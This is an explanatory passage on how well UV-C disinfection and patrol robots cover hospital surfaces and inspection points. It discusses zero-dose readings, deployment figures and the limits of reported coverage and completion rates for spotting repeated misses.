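If the 51 zeros had fallen at random, the chance that none landed on a call bell or a light switch would be less than 1 in a million. An absence of zeros on any other pair of surfaces would have been just as striking, but the chance of this happening for at least one of the 36 possible pairs is still only about 1 in 50,000. The smallest dose above zero was 6 mJ/cm², so surfaces recorded as zero may have received a little light that the meter could not detect.

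The robot stood on each side of the bed in turn, so the positions of the lamp and the furniture largely determined which surfaces were in shadow. It had no learned policy that could have caused the missed areas. Chen and colleagues recommend turning movable objects towards the robot before it starts, and hand-wiping surfaces that are often in shadow.

The bathroom door handle had the most zero readings, but it also received the highest dose in the study, 906 mJ/cm². Something must have varied between stays or between rooms, perhaps the angle of the door. The 30 stays were spread over 17 rooms, but the published tables group the readings by surface, so they can't show whether the same rooms had the problem each time. A hospital would need to know that to fix it.

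### What long deployments leave out

Robots have worked for weeks in real buildings, but the published figures mostly describe how long they kept running. The security robot in *The STRANDS Project* (2016) ran for 28 days in 2015 before its motors stopped responding to commands, which a firmware update later fixed. In the 16-day trial of *Sobi*, the robot spent 69% of its working hours on patrol. It shut itself down after one failed attempt to dock, and someone had to switch it back on. Neither the 28-day run nor the 69% figure shows which corridors the robot failed to visit.

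The inspection robot at the British test facility made 84 trips around nine inspection points and completed 673 of 730 inspection actions, or 92%. Staniaszek and colleagues report the failures only as a total. The completion rate would be the same if all 57 failures had been at one point, where the robot would then have failed on about two thirds of its trips. For the reactor hall, they show nine of the 60 photographs that the robot took of one electronics board, and these look almost identical. Comparing such photographs is a useful independent check for a patrol robot, because a position error would shift the picture.

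Coverage figures also don't show whether a robot repeatedly misses the same places. In *Obstacle-Aware Autonomous Coverage and Navigation for Outdoor Robots* (2026), a robot swept 93.1% to 96.1% of the planned area in five outdoor spaces without human intervention. The paper reports one run in each space, so it doesn't show whether the robot would miss the same 4% to 7% the next day. *The use of a UV-C disinfection robot in the routine cleaning process* found less contamination in two hospital waiting areas with the robot than after manual cleaning alone. That is a real benefit, but average contamination can fall while one armrest stays shaded from the light for months.

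None of these studies independently measured the same surfaces night after night after a robot with a learned policy had run. The rate of repeated misses for such robots is therefore unknown, and a manufacturer that assigns these misses an occurrence rating is guessing until it has data from its own wards.

The evidence also comes from researchers and one manufacturer, not from recalls or official incident reports, so it can't show whether regulators dealt with any repeated misses in 2025 or 2026. A manufacturer should search those records before rating a new robot, but finding nothing would be weak reassurance. Burns and fires are easy to report, but an infection that begins days after a patient touched a bedside table is much harder to trace to a robot, especially if the log lists the table as treated.
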